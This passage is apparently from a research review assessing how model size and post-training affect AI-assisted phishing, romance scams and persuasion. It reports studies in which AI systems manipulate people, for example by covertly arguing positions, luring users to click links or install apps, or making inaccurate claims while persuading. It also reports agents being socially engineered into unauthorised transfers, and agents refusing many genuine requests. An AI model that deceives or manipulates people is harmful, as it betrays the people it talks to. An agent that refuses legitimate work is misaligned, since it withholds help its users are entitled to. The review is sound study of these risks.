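| AI with human help | 56% |

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, and the 42-point gap between the AI emails and the control has a margin of error of about 23 points either way, so the AI emails clearly worked better. But because the control emails weren't personalized, the gap combines the effect of better writing with the effect of knowing something about the recipient, and a human could have supplied both.

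The comparison with human experts is fairer but less precise. Each group had 25 people, so the margin of error on the difference is about 28 points, and the AI could have been much better or worse than the experts without this trial detecting it. The results support little more than the claim that AI emails were in the same range as expert ones in 2024.

The researchers also reported a marked improvement over similar work from a year earlier, which they took as a sign of more capable models. But this compares separate experiments, and a click rate depends on the research behind an email as well as the model that writes it. The comparison therefore can't replace a test in which small and large models write to the same people using the same information.

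More recent trials have used different recipients or measured different outcomes. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and some of them clicked.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated emails instead of receiving them. They found AI-written messages based on public social media posts less suspicious than phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. As in the 2024 trial, the AI emails were personalized and the comparison emails generally weren't. Ratings within the AI group suggest that personalization mattered. Seven of the ten most suspicious AI emails had weak personal details, compared with two of the ten least suspicious.

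*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a better way to isolate this effect, using AI-written messages with four levels of workplace detail. However, the participants knew the messages were simulated and only said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. Because they had been told to think about phishing, their answers are a poor guide to how people act when they are busy clearing their inbox.

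### How a romance-baiting scam divides its work

A scam email can succeed in seconds, but a romance-baiting scam takes weeks or months. The scammer poses as a friend or possible partner, then steers the victim towards a fake investment site. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers.

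Gressel and colleagues call the stages the hook, the line and the sinker. In the hook, workers contact large numbers of people and drop those who seem poor or suspicious. In the line, they exchange messages with the remaining targets every day and build trust. In the sinker, senior staff take over and persuade the victim to invest, often letting them withdraw a small profit first.

The finding that 87% of the staff do conversational work comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. The researchers mapped the division using floor plans that trafficking victims had drawn and staffing data that people in its personnel department confirmed. About 260 people worked on the hook and the line, and about 40 did everything else, including management, technology and money laundering.

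Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites, so the 87% could be quite different at other sites. The pattern behind it is better supported, since insiders consistently said that low-level workers handle the first two stages and then hand the victim over. The 87% is the share of the work that is typed conversation, so it is an upper limit on what a language model might take over. It doesn't show that replacing the workers would save money, and insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI.

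In 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, every insider said that workers used ChatGPT daily. They used it to translate, polish their messages and draft replies. None described an AI handling the whole trust-building stage alone. The interviews came through charities, survivor networks and the researchers' contacts, so they aren't a random sample of compounds, but 34 people agreeing is hard to dismiss. In these accounts, AI helps a human impostor. A larger model might well help more, for instance by translating better into less common languages, but interviews can't measure that.

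The trust-building stage is also hard to spot from the text alone, because the messages are mostly kind. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented conversations of each type through Meta's Llama Guard 3, a program that flags harmful text. It flagged 97.6% of the tax scams but only 2.0% of the romance-baiting chats, and those flags were mistakes. Counting harmful messages would therefore be a poor way to measure how good a model is at this kind of impersonation.

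### A week with an AI friend

To see whether an AI could build trust over a longer period, Gressel and colleagues gave each participant two text-message partners for seven days, a human and an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Participants believed the study was about how people form relationships online and didn't know that either partner was an AI. They had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day.

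Both partners followed the same general plan, which the researchers based on scammers' playbooks but kept platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the conversations, so the results cover the other 22.

Participants trusted the AI more (p = 0.007 for the overall score). Each person rated both partners, so the comparison isn't affected by some people being more trusting than others. The p-value corresponds to an average difference about three times its typical random error, which means the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 1.7 times the one observed. The study therefore gives good evidence that participants trusted the AI more, but only a rough estimate of how much more. The evidence was strongest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and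 feeling connected (p = 0.020). The difference in reliability ratings could more easily have been chance (p = 0.076).

The compliance rates were 46% for the AI and 18% for the humans. Among 22 people, these have to be 10 and 4. (Ten out of 22 is 45.5%, which the paper rounds up.)

| Partner | Installed the app | Share of 22 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 10 | 45% | 27% to 65% |
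| Human | 4 | 18% | 7% to 39% |

Six more people complied with the AI than with the human. To judge whether six is a lot, we need to know how many people complied with both, because only those who treated their two partners differently can show which was more persuasive. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, then six people treated the partners differently and all six favoured the AI. The chance of a split this one-sided, if the partners were equally persuasive, is

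p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

If nobody complied with both, ten people complied only with the AI and four only with the human, and p rises to about 0.18. The three cases in between give about 0.07, 0.11 and 0.15. The difference is therefore significant at the 5% level in only one of the five cases. The 95% confidence interval for the 27-point gap runs from about 9 to 46 points in the most favourable case and from −4 to 59 in the least favourable. Gressel and colleagues describe the AI's compliance rate as significantly higher, but the two percentages alone don't establish that.

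The comparison has a more basic problem, which appears in a footnote. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, and each gave a different reason. Some people who would happily try a productivity app have no interest in puzzles. A fairer test would have swapped the apps for half the participants.

The human baseline was also weak. The human partners came from the lead researcher's university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. The AI's lead over real scammers might be smaller or might not exist.

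The number of human operators matters as much as their skill. If there were four, for example, each would have chatted with five or six participants, and one bored operator could account for much of the gap. In that case, the calculations above would understate the uncertainty, because they treat the 22 participants as independent. Adding more participants without adding more operators wouldn't fix this.

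The AI's main advantage may have been the attention it gave participants. They sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and several praised it as a good listener. It could reply at any time of day and restart a conversation that had gone quiet, which is difficult for someone with other work to do. This attentiveness would also help in a scam, but it comes largely from the software around the model and from post-training that makes assistants friendly. A much smaller model might have the same advantage, but the trial couldn't test this because it included only one AI agent.

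Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, and it fits Levine's truth-default theory. But it may also mean that the clues were fairly obvious after a week. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew from the start that one of their partners was a machine and still couldn't identify it after 15 minutes. The week-long agent didn't face that kind of scrutiny, and neither does a scammer whose victim doesn't suspect an AI.

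The final request, to install a free app, was much easier to grant than a real scammer's would be, and it probably seemed safe because the participants were in a university study. The 45% is therefore not an estimate of how many people would send money. It also excludes the many targets who would never have replied to a stranger, since these participants had agreed to chat every day.

In the operations the insiders described, however, a senior scammer usually takes over to make the final request once the victim trusts the worker who built the friendship. An AI agent could help such an operation without persuading anyone to invest, so the trust scores, which are also the firmer result, may be a better measure of the danger than the number of apps installed.

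## How persuasion changes with model size

Researchers have varied the model far more systematically in studies of political persuasion than in studies of scams. In persuasion trials with tens of thousands of people, participants read a message or chat with an AI about a policy, then say how much they agree with it. The results are good evidence on how size affects persuasion, but much less direct evidence about fraud, because nobody in these trials poses as a relative or a bank.

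### One message from each of 24 models

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024. Each participant gave an opinion on one of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college. About three quarters first read a message of roughly 200 words by a language model, one in twenty read a message by a human, and the remaining fifth, the control group, read nothing. Each of 24 models wrote three messages for each position, 720 in all.

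The 22 open models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave all of them the same post-training and chose model families whose members mostly share a design and training text, which comes close to isolating the effect of size. The other two models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had their developers' own post-training. Their sizes are unpublished, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

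The same relation appears in the preprint and in the journal version, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) titled *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*:

persuasive effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(P / P₀)

Here P is the number of parameters, P₀ is the size of an average model in the sample, and ln is the natural logarithm. A message from the average model therefore moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. The slope of 1.26 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87) gives the gain from any increase in size:

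doubling: 1.26 × ln 2 ≈ 0.87 points

tenfold increase: 1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points

(The paper gives the average size as 37.9 billion parameters. That seems too high for P₀ if the researchers averaged the logarithms, because 14 of the 24 models had 7 billion parameters or fewer. The gains are the same whatever P₀ is.)

Each further 2.9-point gain in persuasion requires a model ten times larger, so differences between large models are small. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 was not significantly less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages.

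The forecast for much larger models depends on which curve is fitted to the data. In an exploratory analysis, a log-logistic curve, which eventually levels off, fitted somewhat better than the logarithmic one. Extended from 300 billion parameters to 30 trillion, the log-logistic curve predicts a gain of only 1.25 points, while the logarithmic curve predicts 5.8. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the two curves did almost equally well, with errors of 1.40 and 1.47, so the data give little reason to prefer either forecast.

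### Does staying on topic explain the advantage?

To find out why larger models did better, the researchers scored each message on three yes-or-no questions: whether it was legible, was about the right issue, and argued for the right side. They called the total, from 0 to 3, task completion. Models that averaged 2 or less had no persuasive effect, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3.

When the researchers added this task-completion score to their statistical model, the relation between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. The two largest models already scored a perfect 3, so if larger models persuade better only because they complete the task more reliably, making them even larger would not make them more persuasive.

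In the journal version, Hackenburg and colleagues are more cautious than in the preprint and call task completion a "potential mediator", meaning a step through which size might have its effect. This caution is justified because they didn't randomly assign task completion to models, so something else, such as better training text, could have improved both the task completion score and persuasion. The score also rises with size, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Size could therefore have a real effect even if the result isn't statistically significant.

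The score also has a low ceiling, so it can distinguish gibberish from a competent argument but not a competent argument from a brilliant one. Even if it explains most of the differences in persuasiveness among weak models, that doesn't show that all competent models are equally persuasive. A larger model might improve in ways that the three questions don't cover, and the adjustment can't rule that out.

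The finding is still useful for assessing short phishing messages, which may mostly need to be coherent and on topic. But someone impersonating a bank employee for half an hour can fail in many more ways.

### From messages to conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested chats instead of single messages. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants, all British adults, some of whom took part more than once. They discussed 707 political positions with 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers measured scale by effective compute instead of parameters.

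Conversations were clearly more persuasive than static messages. A static message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a chat with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. Larger models were more persuasive in conversation too, and the table shows this result beside the earlier one for single messages.

| Models compared | What increases tenfold | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
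|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages, 24 models | Parameters | 2.9 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Conversations, all models | Effective compute | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Conversations, same post-training | Effective compute | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Conversations, developers' own post-training | Effective compute | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The third row is the best estimate of the effect of scale itself, because those models had identical post-training. The last row covers models as companies release them, and differences in their post-training make the effect of scale very hard to see. Its interval includes both zero and a gain of 1.83, so scale may still matter in commercial models.

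The clearest example is GPT-4o. The August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, although the researchers treat both as equal in scale. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 3.5-point gain from scale alone would take about 160 times as much compute. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which used roughly 5 and 12 times as much compute, according to outside estimates.

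### Why the slopes don't compare

Persuasion rises more steeply with model size for single messages than for conversations, with a gain of 2.9 for each tenfold increase in size compared with 1.59. The two papers' figures can't be compared directly, because the 1.26 given for single messages is the gain for each unit of the natural logarithm, a 2.7-fold increase, while the 1.59 for conversations is the gain for a tenfold one.

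That comparison doesn't work either, because compute also depends on how much text a model trains on. Llama 3 8B has little more than half the parameters of Qwen1.5-14B but took more than twice the compute, because Meta trained it on almost four times as much text.

If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same text, compute rises tenfold, so a slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute is also 1.59 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If the developer also uses ten times as much text, compute rises a hundredfold, and the gain per tenfold increase in parameters becomes 2 × 1.59 = 3.18 points.

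Real model families fall between these cases. From the smallest open model in the conversation trials to the largest, parameters rise 810-fold and compute about 5,060-fold, which is roughly a 19-fold increase in compute for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute equals about 2.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters. This is close to the 2.9 for single messages and well inside that estimate's interval, but the agreement could easily be luck because the two results come from different countries, issues and formats.

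### What post-training and personal data add

In the second *Science* experiment, the researchers tried to make models more persuasive. Their most successful method was reward modelling, in which a second model predicts how much each of several possible replies would change the listener's mind and selects the best one. For two open Llama models, this added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same gain would require about 18 times as much compute. Reward modelling also made the 8-billion-parameter Llama as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, which took about 50 times as much compute. Training the models to copy successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

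Reward modelling helped commercial models much less, with an average gain of 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models give more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose between.

A smaller trial also suggests that post-training matters, but it differs on which method works. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of a single 8-billion-parameter model on 835 people. Further training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the previous version. The last stage, which taught the model to prefer the stronger of two arguments, added only 0.03. GPT-4 did no better than neutral text. But with about 167 people in each group, the margin of error on these comparisons is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a modest effect of GPT-4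 or of the last training stage.

Personalisation made the AI only slightly more persuasive. In the *Science* trials, giving the AI a participant's initial views, and in some cases details such as age and party, added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method of personalising added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

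This shouldn't reassure anyone about impersonation, which uses personal details differently. Knowing that somebody is a 60-year-old conservative may help an AI choose an argument about taxes, but an AI that knows their daughter's name can pose as her. Shi and colleagues found that a person's own messages also help a model imitate them.

The most persuasive chats also contained many factual claims, whether or not those claims were true. Telling the AI to focus on information produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. When the researchers told the newer version to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise.

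The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make things up, it produced more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. More likely, a model gets more claims wrong when it makes many of them quickly. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were more accurate, whereas persuasive post-training lowered accuracy.

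### Newer models against campaign advertisements

By early 2026, there was evidence that AI was more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven commercial models on 19,145 people in two experiments, in August and November 2025. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. On immigration, chatting with an AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds.

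The immigration comparison is more reliable than the minimum wage one, in which a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead used a result from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two samples, which gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the AI.

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general capability made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiments only partly support this, because they didn't measure model size or test whether models that score better on other tasks persuade more people. Grok 4 was usually the least persuasive of the seven models, although Chen, Kalla and Le use its score on a difficult knowledge test to illustrate how fast capability was rising.

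The claim relies on a contrast with an earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were only as persuasive as videos and advertisements. But the two papers also differed in how much the chatbots wrote and what instructions they received. The older chatbots wrote a median of 258 to 281 words per conversation, and the newer ones wrote 614 to 757. The 2025 instructions drew on training materials for door-to-door canvassers, while the later experiments gave the AI either a bare request to persuade or the information instructions from the *Science* trials.

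A chat also differs from a video in several ways at once. A seven-turn conversation takes longer than a one-minute advertisement and demands more attention, and only the AI can answer an objection. A campaign deciding where to spend money may not need to know which difference matters, but testing whether the model itself has become more persuasive requires comparing one chat with another.

Grok 4 makes a rough comparison of this kind possible, because it took part in both experiments. If newer models are more persuasive, they should lead Grok 4 by more in November than their predecessors did in August. On the minimum wage, they did:

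| Developer | Older model's lead over Grok 4, August | Newer model's lead over Grok 4, November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | 3.2 points | 6.0 points |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5) | −1.0 points | 3.8 points |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3) | 1.4 points | 2.9 points |

All three leads grew, by about 3 points on average, and the leads on immigration grew as well. This is some evidence that the newer models were better persuaders. However, the random error in each change is around 2.5 points, and the models always argued against the participant's existing view in November, while in August they argued one side to everybody. Some models may be better at persuading people who disagree with them. Even if the improvement is real, it could come from post-training or longer replies as easily as from size.

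The instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. GPT-5 moved opinion by 20.4 points with the bare request and 11.0 with the information instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved it by 17.4 and 20.3, so which model looks more persuasive depends on the instructions. Jones and Bergen saw a similar effect in their Turing test, where a persona put GPT-4.5 ahead of Llama.

### Trials of later models

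*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, against people with a strong incentive to win. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations, and participants weren't told whether their partner was human. On political issues, the AI beat random members of the public by 8.2 points, elite competitive debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

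The researchers then made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With those limits, the AI's advantage over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

An impostor using AI to pass as human has to give up much of what made the AI more persuasive than people, because no person can send 300 well-organised words in less than a second. Participants rated the slower AI as more human-like, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. On the telephone, the AI has to slow down anyway, because a listener can take in only so many spoken words a minute. The constrained AI still matched some very good human persuaders, so a fraudster could get expert-level argument for the cost of computing time.

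None of these experiments measures how much persuasion changes with model size. The developers don't publish parameter counts for most of the models, and the researchers weren't trying to isolate the effect of scale.

Outside paid surveys, AI persuasion can be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people an everyday AI assistant running on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2. For one group, the assistant covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive chat moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations.

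Velez and colleagues attribute this to a lack of opportunity, since 40% of the first group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, but that can explain only part of it. If the hidden arguments affected only the 60% who saw one, the effect on those people was 0.034 / 0.6 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open chat. Presumably, a passing remark is also less persuasive than an argument.

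Scammers can raise the subject themselves, as when a fake police officer mentions an unpaid fine in the first sentence. But they succeed only if the target answers and believes them. The political trials don't test either step, because their participants are paid to take part.

### From politics to fraud

These results plausibly apply to fraud, because scams usually involve persuasion and some of the trials measured actions as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, without revealing that the models were trying to persuade them. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about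 a neutral topic.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3% of the bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional fundraisers, so its advantage over people extended from changing opinions to changing at least one action. The researchers also found that participants were hardly any more likely to suspect lying when more of their partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). This suggests that fraud victims may not notice invented facts.

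The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. This fading does little to protect against fraud, because a fraudster needs the belief to last only until the payment goes through.

Two studies suggest that a model's apparent identity has little effect on how persuasive it is. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, one group chatted with a Claude that claimed to be human and another with a Claude that said it was an AI. The chats had a persuasive effect of 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the false claim changed that effect by 0.00 points, with a margin of error of about 0.065. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) similarly found that the country people thought a model came from made no difference.

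In Tu and colleagues' phone scams, by contrast, the claimed organisation and its story made the largest difference. A request for a Social Security number is reasonable from a payroll office but not from a stranger, whereas an argument about the minimum wage is equally good whoever makes it. The political trials therefore leave out the part of fraud that depends most on impersonation, and we can't tell from their slopes whether a larger model is better at maintaining a false identity when the target starts asking questions.

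Changes in opinion may also be a poor guide to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and found almost no correlation between how much each changed opinions and how many signatures it won (r = 0.05). In a second experiment, the correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18. Both estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.55 for the first and a wider one for the second. The strategies' effects on signing also varied little, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which would weaken any correlation.

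The result for information is more convincing. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get a signature. If larger models persuade mainly by supplying more information, their advantage could shrink or disappear when the goal is an action. The AI also got most of its extra signatures from people who already supported the cause. A scam victim doesn't already want to send money to a stranger, though a worried parent already wants to help their child.

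The stakes were also tiny. Participants could give away part of an unexpected £1, which is very different from emptying a savings account, and they had good reason to trust a university survey. Google DeepMind's experiments on financial and health decisions are closer to the subject of many scams. In these political trials, the most that participants handed over was a signature or a small donation.

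A persuasive effect is an average across people, so it doesn't show how many of them would comply with a request. A gain of 3 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everybody moved by 3 points and perhaps nobody would act differently. It could also mean that 6% of people moved by 50 points, and some of them might pay. The 1.59-point gain from a tenfold increase in compute therefore doesn't mean 1.59 extra victims per hundred people. Estimating the number of extra victims would take a trial that measures how many people comply with requests from models of different sizes with the same post-training. The petition and donation experiments can't provide that estimate because they used commercial models that differ in much more than size.

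## Tests that replace human victims with AI systems

Measuring how many people comply with models of different sizes would take thousands of participants, and a developer would have to repeat the trial for every new model. Many researchers instead have one language model try to manipulate another, which plays the victim. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), a paper on simulated phishing, gives the usual reasons: experiments on people are expensive and slow, and they cover few scenarios. Simulation also avoids the ethical problem of defrauding volunteers. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) adds that role-play between models is repeatable, but concedes that it can't capture how varied and unpredictable real people are.

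Replacing human victims with AI systems makes much larger tests practical. The week-long friendship trial by Gressel and colleagues produced results for 22 people, while OpenAI could run 1,000 simulated conversations for each model it wanted to compare.

### MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the safety document for its early 2025 model, describes a test called MakeMePay, in which one model plays a con artist and another plays the mark. The mark is always GPT-4o, which has just received an imaginary $100 and is told to use it rationally. OpenAI scored each con artist on how often it got any payment and what share of the available money it took.

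GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model yet, got paid most often, in 57% of conversations. But deep research, a model OpenAI built for research tasks, took the most money, 21% of the total. GPT-4.5 tended to ask for only two or three dollars. Deep research averaged $21 per conversation and got paid in fewer than 57% of them, so its average payment must have been above $37 (21 / 0.57), and GPT-4.5's must have been below that.

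In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate", without arousing suspicion. The model loses if GPT-4o can identify the word afterwards, and it breaks the rules if it says the word first. GPT-4.5 won 72% of these games. Deep research won 24%, which was worse than GPT-4o did in the same role.

GPT-4.5's results are consistent with larger models performing better, but the models also differed in post-training. Neither game tests impersonation directly, because a model can succeed without convincing the target that it is anyone in particular. The target in MakeMeSay also has no reason to avoid saying "crate", whereas a bank customer has good reason to protect an account number.

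OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's persuasion risk as medium, the highest rating its rules allowed for release. In the same document, it said it was reconsidering how to test persuasion, because real influence also depends on personalisation, distribution and repeated contact.

### Google DeepMind's tests on people

Google DeepMind's 2024 tests had similar aims but used human participants from Prolific. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports the results for four models. In "Charm Offensive", 100 people role-played a conversation between old friends and then rated the model. In "Hidden Agenda", participants thought the chatbot was there to help them learn something, while it tried to get them to click a suspicious link, find an email address or run some code.

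| Model | Felt a personal connection | Clicked the link | Found the address | Ran the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 65% | 43% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 69% | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82% | 36% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 80% | 34% | 9% | 11% |

Ultra, the larger of the two Gemini 1.0 models, persuaded fewer people to click but more people to do the other two things, so these results don't show that larger models are consistently more persuasive. In a third test, participants were asked to give part of a £20 bonus to charity. Average donations ranged from £2.61 to £4.10, and no model did significantly better than simply asking people how much they would like to give.

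Google DeepMind has since moved to larger human trials of manipulation. OpenAI's two games survive mainly in academic work, alongside many newer automated tests.

### Do the automated tests agree?

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and seven other automated tests on the same 15 models, which ranged from 3 billion parameters to leading commercial systems. Every test that needed a simulated target used the same one. The average rank correlation among the eight reliable tests was only 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It should be much higher if the tests all measured a single ability. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

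Refusals are part of the reason the tests disagree. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refused attempt as zero, which combines efficacy (how often attempts succeed) with propensity (how often a model makes them). Suppose a model refuses half of its MakeMePay conversations and gets $20 in each of the others. Its average is $10, the same as a model that always tries and gets $10 each time, although the first model gets twice as much when it tries. Refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter, so most of the disagreement has other causes.

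Generally more capable models did better in most tests of honest persuasion, but not in two of the three manipulation tests. The pattern is tentative because there were so few tests, but it is a reason not to assume that the gains from size in political persuasion carry over to fraud.

### AI agents as the real victims

An AI agent that can make payments for its user can be a real victim of impersonation, as well as a stand-in for a human one. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, that tests how easily such agents fall for impostors. Each agent has access to simulated apps for activities such as banking, messaging and shopping. GPT-5.4 always plays the attacker, who poses as someone such as the user's mother. The attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised transfer or gives away sensitive information.

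All 11 models fell for some attacks. The table shows eight of the models, plus a version of the smallest model with extra defensive training. The last column is the share of checkable claims that the agent checked.

| Agent | Attack success, Chinese | Attack success, English | Claims checked, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | not tested | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
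| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 75.0% | 6.7% |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with defensive training | 38.8% | 41.3% | 24.7% |

Stronger models were only roughly better at resisting. GPT-6 did best in Chinese and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B did worst, but in English Seed-2.0 did worse than Qwen3-8B, and GPT-5.4 lost most of its advantage. The closest comparison by size is between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-Plus. Qwen3.6-Plus did better by 9 points in Chinese and 15 in English, but it is also from a newer generation, so size may not be the reason.

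Training made a much larger difference. Practice against simulated attacks cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B in Chinese by about 45 percentage points without changing the model's size. The model practised against GPT-5.4, which was also the attacker in the benchmark, so it might do less well against a different attacker.

An agent can also look secure because it refuses too much. GPT-5.4 turned down 45% of genuine requests in a separate set of harmless tasks. The sensitivity measure from the listening tests (d′) can account for this if a refusal counts as answering "fake":

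| Agent | Attacks resisted, Chinese | Genuine requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 45.0% | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 99.4% | 55.0% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-8B with defensive training | 61.2% | 5.0% | 1.93 |

Without extra instructions, GPT-5.4 resisted more attacks than the trained Qwen3-8B but was worse at distinguishing attacks from genuine requests. These results are rough because agents could check every genuine request but not every attack.

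Attacks succeeded far more often at the difficulty level where agents could no longer reach the user's family, so He and colleagues conclude that being able to verify claims is the main defence. But attackers at that level also knew much more about the user, so either change could be responsible. Agents seldom checked claims even when they could.

*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark, let the attacker use forged images, documents, websites and videos. It tested seven models on 608 tasks, and attack success ranged from 7.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct comparison, adding forged material raised success from 19.9% to 29.2%, even though the agents checked more claims. GPT-5.6 Sol is a very capable model, yet attacks worked on it more than twice as often as on the lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash. The trade-off for Claude Opus 5's low rate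 was that it refused 32.1% of legitimate requests. Attack success was lower overall than in the text-only benchmark, but the tasks and the attacking model were different, so this doesn't show that agents have improved.

Simulation also lets researchers test single cues and tactics in isolation. Among human victims, the evidence for gradual commitment comes from interviews and payment records. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, kept the history and the request the same and changed only whether the sender invoked an earlier, limited agreement. Invoking it raised the share of unauthorised requests by the receiving agent from 43.3% to 96.7%. All the agents ran on one model with 4 billion parameters, which may be far more sensitive to such an appeal than a person. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that deception influenced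 other agents more than honest persuasion or threats did, and that no model was clearly the best persuader across settings.

These benchmarks don't show how model size affects impersonation. SEA has realistic impostors but uses only one attacking model, while MakeMePay compares many attacking models on a task that doesn't require a convincing identity.

### Does a simulated target behave like a person?

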